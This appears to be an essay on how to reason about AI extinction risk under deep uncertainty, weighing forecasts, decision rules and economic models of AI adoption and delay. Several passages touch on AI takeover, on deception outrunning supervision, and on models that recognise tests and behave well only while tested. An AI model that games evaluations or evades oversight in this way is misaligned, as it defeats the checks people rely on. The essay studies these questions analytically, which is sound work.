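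This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about how fast AI will advance. It is a much weaker reason to distrust them about extinction, because the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and how high they put the long-run risks. Even a reader who adopted the experts' median instead would only move from 0.38% to 3%. That increase matters, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky, who, according to Kraus, told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

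The institute has since set up a larger panel that answers questions regularly. Its first results, in November 2025, came from 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. On average they gave a 23% chance that AI would advance rapidly by 2030, becoming able to do years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance that it would advance slowly and remain a useful assistant. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. An expert who gets such dates right may still be wrong about whether a system with those abilities will try to take over.

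Aschenbrenner thought people who had predicted AI progress well deserved some trust about its dangers. Cowen had been as agnostic about when AGI would arrive as he later was about extinction, and he had turned out to be wrong about AGI. Aschenbrenner wrote that the people who had foreseen the progress were now worried about controlling AI. Several of those who built OpenAI's GPT-3 and worked out how performance improves with scale, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, had left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. Aaronson makes a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that he should at least move towards Yudkowsky and Soares's view because he did not see as far ahead as they did.

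That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only naive people worry about AI. But the people who foresaw rapid progress could extend a measured curve, which showed that models made fewer errors as developers gave them more data and computing power. Nobody has a similar curve for how control over AI changes as AI becomes more capable. And not everyone who expected rapid progress is afraid of it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu forecast AI progress at the research group Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, and they reject the case for doom.

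Studies of older long-range forecasts suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the subject. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright found that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a study of political forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

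Cowen's claim that "no one is good" at medium-term prediction is too sweeping, at least for predictions about which computing technologies will exist. It is more defensible for predictions about a technology's effects on society, where forecasters have no steady trend to extend. Cowen himself seems to accept some medium-term forecasts. A statement he signed in July 2026 said, according to the Cato Institute, that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

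### The demand for a mathematical model

On the podcast EconTalk in May 2023, Cowen explained what evidence would persuade him, in remarks quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. He said that people who worry about a pandemic or climate change can point to models, and that others can examine the assumptions and test the results against data. He had asked many well-informed people for a model of how AI would end the world, and as far as he could tell, nobody had produced one in twenty years. Instead, people wrote long online essays, which he thought mainly made readers anxious.

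One reader replied by imagining someone ten million years ago who suspected that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. No trend in sloth deaths would have revealed the danger. The worrier could have explained it only with a speculative story about chimpanzees' descendants inventing weapons, the kind of argument Cowen distrusts. The example shows that a danger can be real even when there is no data to model it, although the same lack of data would be expected if the danger were imaginary.

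Another reader offered $300 for a model of one part of the problem, whether an AI that improves itself would keep speeding up. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines dig up the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that turns code into a form computers can run, can also make itself more efficient, but the gains soon run out. Whether AI would be more like the mining machines or the compiler depends on how much ability each round of effort adds. The reader suggested testing any proposed model by checking whether it also implied, falsely, that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982.

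In one simple simulation, AI systems became better aligned at first and then much worse once their skill at deception overtook people's ability to supervise them. Its creator sent it to Cowen and reported that he agreed it was cool, but not actual evidence. Cowen was right, because the simulation assumes that deception will outrun supervision, so it can't show that this will happen.

More serious models existed, but most of them dealt with timing. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI that would transform the economy, and her colleague Tom Davidson had modelled how fast AI might then speed up its own development. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith came closer to what Cowen wanted in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the danger up to 2070 into six claims and estimated the probability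 of each, assuming the earlier ones were true:

- People will be able to build advanced AI that plans and acts on its own (65%).
- They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that are tempting to use but seek power (40%).
- Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
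- That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures together gives about 5%. A critic can see exactly which figures to dispute, which is much of what Cowen wanted. Changing the third figure from 40% to 10%, for example, lowers the result to about 1.3%. But the figures are Carlsmith's own judgments, and there is no data set to test them against.

An economist might prefer a model of incentives, in which AI companies, regulators and perhaps the AI systems themselves respond to one another. But people don't demand such a model for every danger. Governments judge the risk of a war over Taiwan by running war games and consulting specialists. The COVID-19 models that Cowen gave as an example had a solid basis only for infection, and their builders had to guess how the public would behave. Hayek, whom Cowen cites, was also sceptical of models that predicted catastrophe.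 In his Nobel lecture he complained that the media had publicised *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used a computer model to warn of global collapse, but had ignored the economists who strongly criticised it.

In April 2025 a team that included the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, along with the models behind its dates. A physicist who blogs as titotal then published a long critique of those models. In one version of the models, each doubling of the length of tasks AI can handle takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take only fifty months. In this version, AI can therefore handle tasks of any length within about four years, almost regardless of what it can do today.

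Cowen linked to the critique under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles", called it excellent and said the team should have submitted their work to a journal. Mowshowitz found this baffling. One of his readers answered that expert reviewers could have found the faults before publication, whereas most of the audience could not check the mathematics and would be impressed by pages of technical appendices. This is a good argument for peer review, and the team accepted some of titotal's points. But the errors concerned when very capable AI would arrive, and they don't show whether it would be dangerous.

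### Whether extinction probabilities are too unreliable to use

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further than Cowen in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that a government needs a justification citizens can examine before it restricts what people do, and that no existing estimate of extinction risk from AI provides one.

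An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike without having seen one, because they understand orbits and can count craters. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can check whether a person's judgment is any good when the event is so rare.

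Such a check would be hard even with many outcomes to compare. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters, and another gives each of them 0.1%. If none of the disasters happens, the second forecaster looks better. But even if the first forecaster were exactly right, there would be a 37% chance that none would happen. A hundred outcomes would therefore do little to distinguish two forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of ten, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

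Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will probably be catastrophic are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. And a forecaster who can't tell whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a million loses very little under the usual scoring rules by saying one in a hundred.

The tournament's organisers found another reason for distrust when they surveyed the public. People who answered in percentages gave a median chance of about 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave about 1 in 30 million. Most respondents had probably never thought about the question before, so the result is better evidence about public surveys than about specialists. But the specialists disagreed too, and after two months of argument the worried group's median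 was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

The most obvious reply is that all this makes low estimates unreliable too. As Kraus puts it, "Uncertainty cuts both ways".

Another reply is that governments already act on judgments that fail this test. No president has a record of nuclear wars or a theory that gives their frequency, but presidents still have to judge whether a particular move makes one more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that such judgments are usually comparative. An adviser can say that putting missiles on alert raises the danger of war without knowing whether that danger was 0.1% or 1% beforehand. Similarly, someone may have good reason to think that a dangerous AI model should be made harder to steal without knowing whether the total risk from AI is 1% or 20%.

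Narayanan and Kapoor's case is convincing against a law that takes effect when the estimated risk of extinction passes an exact figure, because nobody could tell whether the risk had passed it. Their case is much weaker against treating the full range of estimates as a reason to investigate, since careful people who have studied the question keep giving answers far above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to choose policies that make sense whether the risk turns out to be high or low.

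## How to choose when the odds are unknown

A government that can't tell whether the risk from AI is 0.1% or 40% still has to decide whether companies may go ahead. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in that position. An invented example shows how the rules differ.

Suppose advanced AI is either safe or unsafe, and nobody knows which. Going ahead now yields 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it isn't. Waiting lets people find out which it is before they decide. If it is safe, they go ahead and end up with 90, because the delay reduces the benefit by 10. If it is unsafe, they stop and end up with 0.

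| | AI is safe | AI is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Wait, then decide | 90 | 0 |

### Four rules for choosing

An option's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that AI is unsafe, going ahead has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p, and waiting has an expected value of 90(1 − p). Waiting has the higher expected value once p exceeds about 1%. At 5%, going ahead is worth 45 and waiting is worth 85.5.

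The usual objection is that this rule requires a probability, which someone facing radical uncertainty doesn't have. In the example, a rough idea is often enough, because anyone whose whole range lies above 1% should wait. Someone with a range of 0.1% to 40% gets no clear answer, since going ahead is better at the low end and waiting is better at the high end, but they can still compare the possible mistakes. Waiting when the true figure is 0.1% loses about 9, while going ahead when it is 40% loses 394.

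The answer also depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is. If the loss were a billion instead of 1,000, waiting would be better at any risk above one in a hundred million. People who think extinction would prevent an enormous future can arrive at figures like that, which reminded Cowen of Pascal's wager.

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald brought into decision theory in the 1940s, doesn't use probabilities. People who follow it choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Here they wait, because the worst case of waiting is 0, which is better than −1,000. The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard objection in 1975. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but they would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. A follower of maximin must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

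Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the gap between what people get and the most they could have got by choosing differently, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest possible regret is 1,000 for going ahead and 10 for waiting, so someone following this rule also waits.

The trouble with minimax regret is that an option nobody takes can change the choice between two others. Suppose tomatoes earn a gardener 10 in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one, while beans earn 4 in a dry summer and 5 in a wet one. The largest regret is 5 with tomatoes and 6 with beans, so the gardener plants tomatoes. If rice is added as an option, earning nothing in a dry summer and 12 in a wet one, the largest regrets become 12 for tomatoes, 7 for beans and 10 for rice. The gardener then switches from tomatoes to beans,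 even though the earnings from both are unchanged.

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Governments agreed to a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats uncertainty as safety, but it doesn't specify which measures to take. Under the strong version, nobody may start a possibly dangerous activity until someone has shown that it is safe, and the open letter of March 2023 came close to this position.

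In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because precautions have dangers too. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others with the disease. Applied to AI, the principle forbids building it, because it might be unsafe. It also forbids waiting, because a less careful rival might build AI first, or people might die of diseases that AI would have cured. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook the rest.

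He kept a narrower rule, that people should guard against the worst outcome when it would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, as long as the precaution isn't too burdensome and doesn't create dangers of similar size. In the example, waiting passes this test easily, but only because nobody else can build AI in the meantime.

### A rival who may not wait

Now suppose that a rival builds the same AI during the wait with probability q. The result is then worth only 80 if AI is safe, since the rival has the lead, and still −1,000 if it isn't. Waiting is worth

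(1 − q) × 90(1 − p) + q × [80(1 − p) − 1,000p],

and the risk has to be higher before it pays.

| Chance that the rival builds during the wait | Waiting is better if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 3% |
| 90% | about 16% |
| 100% | never |

Suppose two people know equally little about AI, are equally afraid of it, and both put the risk at 10%. One thinks the rival is as likely as not to build it, and should wait. The other is 90% sure that the rival will build it, and should go ahead. Cowen's argument about China amounts to saying that q, the probability that the rival builds it, is close to 1.

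The rules that ignore probabilities work poorly once the rival is included. Both options can now end at −1,000, so maximin no longer favours either. Minimax regret favours waiting whether the rival has a 1% or a 99% chance of building, because going ahead could lead to a regret of 1,000, while waiting could lead to a regret of at most 20. If the rival is certain to build, the rule favours going ahead. Using a rough guess about q is surely better than using a rule that treats 1% and 99% alike.

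Waiting also helps only if people learn something from it. If they don't, they can only go ahead later, for a payoff of 90 instead of 100, or give up, which they could have done at the start. In that case, waiting is never better than making the best choice immediately. Real tests would catch some unsafe systems and miss others. If they catch half and there is no rival, waiting is best when the risk is between about 2% and 15%. Above 15%, the tests would miss so many unsafe systems that giving up AI altogether is the best choice.

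### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the general argument in the 1970s while studying whether to develop wilderness. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered land that could be developed now or later but never restored. They showed that if people will learn more over time about what the land is worth undeveloped, even a planner who doesn't mind risk should be more reluctant to develop it than the expected benefits alone would suggest. Claude Henry independently reached the same result that year. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose irreversible projects too often.

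Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the example without a rival, at a 5% risk, waiting and then going ahead regardless is worth 35.5, while waiting and then deciding is worth 85.5. The difference of 50 is the option value, and it comes entirely from the one case in twenty in which people find out in time that the AI is unsafe.

This argument favours whichever course leaves more choices open, which may not be delay. If American companies would never regain a lead they gave up, waiting is partly irreversible too. A planner has to consider both losses, even though extinction is more final than losing a lead.

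In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman pointed out that extreme disasters are too rare to leave much data on how likely they are. An analyst who allows for this uncertainty will find that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets bigger. If each doubling of the loss only halves its probability, for example, losses of 2, 4, 8 and so on each add the same amount to the expected loss, and the total has no limit. Weitzman also assumed that people's welfare falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. On these assumptions, society should pay almost anything to make the worst outcomes slightly less likely. He was writing about climate change, but his list of other possible catastrophes included runaway computer systems.

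William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result requires extreme outcomes to be unusually probable and people to be very averse to risk. Unlike real people, those with the preferences Weitzman assumed would give up nearly everything they had to remove the tiniest chance of extinction, such as from an asteroid. I find this persuasive against anyone who treats extinction by AI as an infinite loss. Once someone gives it a finite value, however large, its probability matters again. But Weitzman was right that a shortage of data on disasters is a reason to keep taking them seriously.

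### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists who model AI regulation disagree about how people would find out whether AI is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn this over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a technology that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. As long as it doesn't come, people grow more confident that it never will. The best policy is to start slowly, in the sectors where the technology could do the least harm, and to speed up as confidence grows.

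In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%. After a disaster, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is between one and five times what they produce. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

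Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people should adopt the better technology more slowly because they assume that a more powerful technology does more harm when it goes wrong. And if the benefits will keep growing for a very long time, starting a few years late makes little difference to their total value.

In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too fast because other people bear part of the damage. A tax on its use or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could slow them down. Both depend on the government being able to enforce them and on no foreign country gaining by ignoring them. The model also assumes that the economy survives the disaster, so the 40 and 60 years don't estimate how long to delay a technology that might kill everyone.

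Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning. In his model, people discover the harm only by using AI, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to notice. If they can withdraw it afterwards, a regulator may be right to hurry adoption even when AI will probably do more harm than good at first. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If people can't learn whether AI is harmful, adopting it makes sense only when the probability of harm is below 25%. If using it in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, adopting it makes sense up to about 39%, because people can withdraw it before the second period if it is.

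If people can't withdraw AI, caution becomes worthwhile again, though a limited trial may still be better than none. Gans was mostly thinking of job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His assumption that people learn about harms through use is more realistic for those, because a laboratory can't show how millions of office workers will use a chatbot. People could learn about the risk of extinction this way only from weaker systems.

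*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning in both ways. In the paper's model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it worries too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. The limit caps how far the company may scale by each date, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it were running the company itself with only the public evidence. A company that likes risk but still stays below the cap must have a good reason for caution, and society benefits from that caution too.

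Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that, in hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because stronger systems had caused no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. This supports Cowen's remark that people can do more for safety once they have seen more of the technology. But nobody could have been sure of that outcome in 2023, and one good outcome is weak evidence that the odds were good. The model also includes only one company, so we can't use it to decide whether a country with rivals should impose a speed limit alone.

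### How much risk growth would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction directly against gains in consumption. In his simplest model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. Running AI for one more year therefore gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses 1% of six years' worth, or 6%, so it is worth doing. As people get richer, they value another year of life more highly relative to a year's consumption, and they should stop running AI once a year of life is worth ten times as much.

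How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, they should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If welfare instead approaches a ceiling, they should stop after about four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction to become 57% richer. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all under either assumption, because 2% of six years' consumption is 12% of one year's consumption, more than the 10% they would gain.

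Jones says that he made up both the 1% and the 2%. No forecaster could tell such figures apart, yet on the first assumption, moving from 1% to 2% changes the answer from running AI for 40 years to never switching it on. A calculation this sensitive cannot settle the matter for either side.

AI that prolonged lives would justify a greater existential risk, because people tire less quickly of extra years than of extra consumption. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) put the acceptable risk for fairly risk-averse people at 2% or less, but at about 25% if AI also halves mortality.

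It is much easier to justify spending money on safety than to decide whether to stop. Jones (2025) pointed out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, provided the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

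*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a stronger result of the same kind. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare would often give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a seemingly negligible risk of extinction. Someone who agrees with Cowen that the risk is "distant" could therefore still want to spend a good deal on safety.

### When to build it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to make AI risk a serious subject, but his recent work includes an argument for building superintelligence fairly soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares them to a patient who needs risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day without any help from AI. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence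 would give them 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it now lengthens their expected lives as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit is 33%.

These limits compare launching at once with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer, and finds that people should often wait, usually for less than ten years. They should wait longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress. If progress is fast, the AI is soon safe enough to launch, and if there is almost none, waiting achieves little.

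He expects progress to be fastest once researchers have the finished system to work with. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore hurry to finish the system, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. If they can also run safety tests during the pause, they shouldn't fix a release date in advance, but release the system soon if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, as in the example in which waiting reveals the answer.

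Cowen reposted the abstract of Bostrom's paper without comment in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The paper fits Cowen's conclusion that we should go ahead with AI better than it fits his reasons. Bostrom takes high estimates of the risk seriously and argues that even a high risk may be worth accepting. His argument depends on predicting what superintelligence would do for medicine, and a radical agnostic can't make that kind of forecast.

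The result also depends on leaving out everyone who hasn't been born. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, for someone who counts future generations, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. He added a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* saying that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall.

A regulator would have to make promises before knowing how fast safety research will go. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator that promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and, so that a rival can't catch up, to delay AI by no more than a year. He takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In his scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would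 have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, because development would take 18 at full speed and the regulator allows 12 more.

The company also has to develop the AI in that time. Gan suggests that it first put everything into safety and then follow its original development plan, starting a year late. Growth in computing power partly offsets the delay. The company's computing power quadruples in a year, so it can follow the old plan with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use others for more safety research. Even when safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to fulfill both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

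If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises. Nobody has measured how productive it is, and the 75% is one group's judgment, so these results are better for showing what a regulator needs to find out than for predicting what a pause would achieve. Gan also treats the rival as a fixed deadline, whereas *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a rival that makes choices too. Two states race to deploy AGI. The longer each spends on safety, the more likely its system is to be aligned, but each also has to consider what happens if the other deploys first.

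### The argument against staking everything

Earlier in March 2023, Alexander had published a different argument for caution, borrowed from gambling, on Astral Codex Ten. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money gamblers should stake on a favourable bet that they can repeat. Suppose a gambler has $1,000 and a fair coin. Heads returns three dollars for every dollar staked, and tails returns nothing. Staking everything ten times in a row gives an expected result of about $57,700, but the gambler ends up with nothing in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Under Kelly's formula, the gambler should stake a quarter of their money each time. Five heads and five tails would then turn $1,000 into about $1,800.

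Alexander thought most technologies were good bets of this kind, and that countries had lost a great deal by being too timid about nuclear power. If such a technology fails, people lose part of what they have and can try others. But he thought developing a technology that could destroy the world means "betting 100%", which nobody should do even when the odds are good.

Several of his readers on Astral Codex Ten objected that Kelly's formula isn't an alternative to maximising expected value. It gives the best stake for someone whose welfare rises with the logarithm of their money, whereas someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything each time. They were right, and the argument depends mostly on the logarithmic assumption. On a logarithmic scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so anyone who adopts the scale has already decided never to risk it. Nordhaus's reply to Weitzman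 applies here too.

Another reader thought Kelly's reasoning supported AI research, because developers make many separate bets, such as a chess program, a chatbot or an image generator, and a Kelly gambler who keeps winning should raise the stakes. This is a fair description of AI up to now, but not of a single system that could do irreversible harm, because people who lose that bet can't make a smaller one next time.

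A third reader said that refusing a technology is also a 100% bet, since it stakes everything on the technology being as bad as its critics say. That would be true of a permanent ban, but people who only wait can change their minds later. A fourth reader pointed out that they may lose that choice if somebody else builds AGI first, whereas a gambler can always walk away from a casino.

### Policies that don't need an estimate

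Some measures make sense whether the risk is 0.1% or 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who thought extinction probabilities were too unreliable to guide policy, proposed a set of such measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that people will suddenly lose control of it. But they accept that they could be wrong and ask what governments should do while people disagree so deeply.

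They reject the compromise of taking some of the drastic measures that pessimists want. Suppose a government allows only a few licensed companies to build powerful AI. If the pessimists are right, fewer companies can make a catastrophic mistake. If the pessimists are wrong, the government has concentrated power in those companies, made everyone depend on the same few systems, and kept useful tools from the people who defend against attacks.

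Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Governments can pay for research on AI risks, hire people who understand the technology, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report accidents. They can also encourage software developers to use AI to find weaknesses in their programs before attackers do. None of these measures requires a forecast, and most would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

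But some of their proposals are riskier than others. They also favour more competition and the open release of AI models, so that no single failure is catastrophic, but acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Somebody who puts the risk at 20% has good reason to accept accident reporting and reject the open release of models. Resilience also helps more against some dangers than others. Hospitals with good backups can recover from a cyberattack, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences whether the customer is a terrorist or an AI. But if an AI had already taken control, nobody would be in a position to recover.

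The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". The second edition, published in February 2026, explains that AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report also says that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. This makes waiting less valuable, because an unsafe system could pass by behaving well only during tests.

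One way to ease the dilemma is to decide in advance what to do if particular evidence appears. Several AI companies have published such plans. For example, a company may promise that if tests show a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it will add safeguards and protect the model against theft before releasing it. The company doesn't have to say beforehand how likely that result is, and the promise requires little of it if the tests find nothing. The promise protects people only if the tests can detect the danger and the company keeps its word when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

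## Unknown long-run effects and Cowen's earlier defence of acting anyway

A decision table with four outcomes leaves out almost everything that will follow from a choice. If a government delays AI by a year, different people will meet and have children, and some of their descendants may start wars or cure diseases. Philosophers call people clueless about an act when they have no idea whether its long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Cowen argued in a 2006 paper that people should still act when the stakes are large, even though they can't predict the long-run effects. Critics of his 2023 post could use much of that paper to argue against it.

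### Two beaches and a dog

The philosopher James Lenman drew attention to the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), an attack on consequentialism, the view that people should judge acts by their consequences. He imagines a commander choosing between two French beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is probably much better than the other, and the future of civilisation may depend on the choice, but the commander has no military reason to prefer either. The only difference he knows of is that landing at the first beach will break a dog's leg.

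Someone who adds up the foreseeable consequences will choose the second beach for the dog's sake. Lenman thinks the dog is at best an extremely weak reason, because the total difference in the beaches' consequences, which nobody knows, would dwarf a broken leg. He thinks most choices are like this. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a story about Johann Kühberger, a director of music at Passau cathedral, who told his successor that as a boy he had rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

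Trivial acts can have effects that large by changing who is born. A driver who stops at a yellow light delays the cars behind, and a delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives that night. Everything that child and its descendants do then depends partly on the driver.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the effects of an act don't fade over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the driver grows with each generation. She also argues that the good and bad effects can't be expected to roughly cancel out, because the more unforeseen effects an act has, the further from zero their sum is likely to be. For example, if someone keeps tossing a coin, adding a point for heads and subtracting one for tails, the total will be about 8 points from zero on average after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000.

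Greaves still thinks people have good reason to help an old lady across the road. Helping her might lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, but for every story in which it does, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. If a person gives the two stories equal probability, the possible dictators don't affect which act has the higher expected value, and helping is better because the lady crosses safely. This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, which fails as a general rule. Greaves defends it only for cases like this, where the stories match exactly, and adds that anyone who rejected it everywhere would have no grounds for trusting medical trials.

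She calls such cases simple and worries more about complex ones, where people have some reason to think that an act's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than the alternative's, some reason to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is paying for mosquito nets. Saving children from malaria changes the size of the population, which could be good or bad for everyone else. Foreign charity may also make governments less inclined to provide health care themselves. Unlike in simple cases, the reasons on each side don't match, because the arguments that the world has too many people are not mirror images of the arguments that it has too few. No plausible principle requires a person to give each side 50% just because the debate is unsettled.

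### Cowen on the bomber and the windstorm

In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), Cowen argued that "radical uncertainty about the distant future" should not stop people from judging options by their consequences.

Cowen's first example is a suicide bomber who wants to set off a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the bomber would save millions of lives. It would also change who is born afterwards, perhaps adding a future Hitler, and the explosion might have led to disarmament. Cowen thinks any reasonable person would stop the bomber anyway, because the distant future is radically uncertain either way and stopping the bomber saves those lives. The long-run outlook probably favours stopping the bomber too, since an explosion could encourage more attacks or start a general collapse. He asks anyone who still has doubts to imagine an attack on the whole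 United States, and then on the whole world.

Greaves and Mogensen both attribute to Cowen the view that unforeseen effects cancel out. But he writes that we can't count on them to cancel out for all or even most small changes. His argument requires only that nobody has a reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour the explosion.

Cowen also argues that the future might be short, for instance because an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Only the near effects would matter then, so if nobody can calculate anything about a long future, the possibility of a short one should decide the choice. But this argument works equally well for the dog, which Cowen suspects should count for very little.

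To explain why, he describes a "Principle of Roughness". When two options differ in complicated ways, people may judge them roughly equal, and they can still be roughly equal after one gets slightly better. Someone who can't rank Beethoven above Mozart need not do so after the discovery of one more lovely two-minute piano piece by Beethoven, though fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth could justify it. Similarly, the dog's leg matters too little to decide between the beaches when the effects on the war are so uncertain. But if landing at one beach would kill a hundred civilians and landing at the other would kill none, Cowen thinks the choice is obvious.

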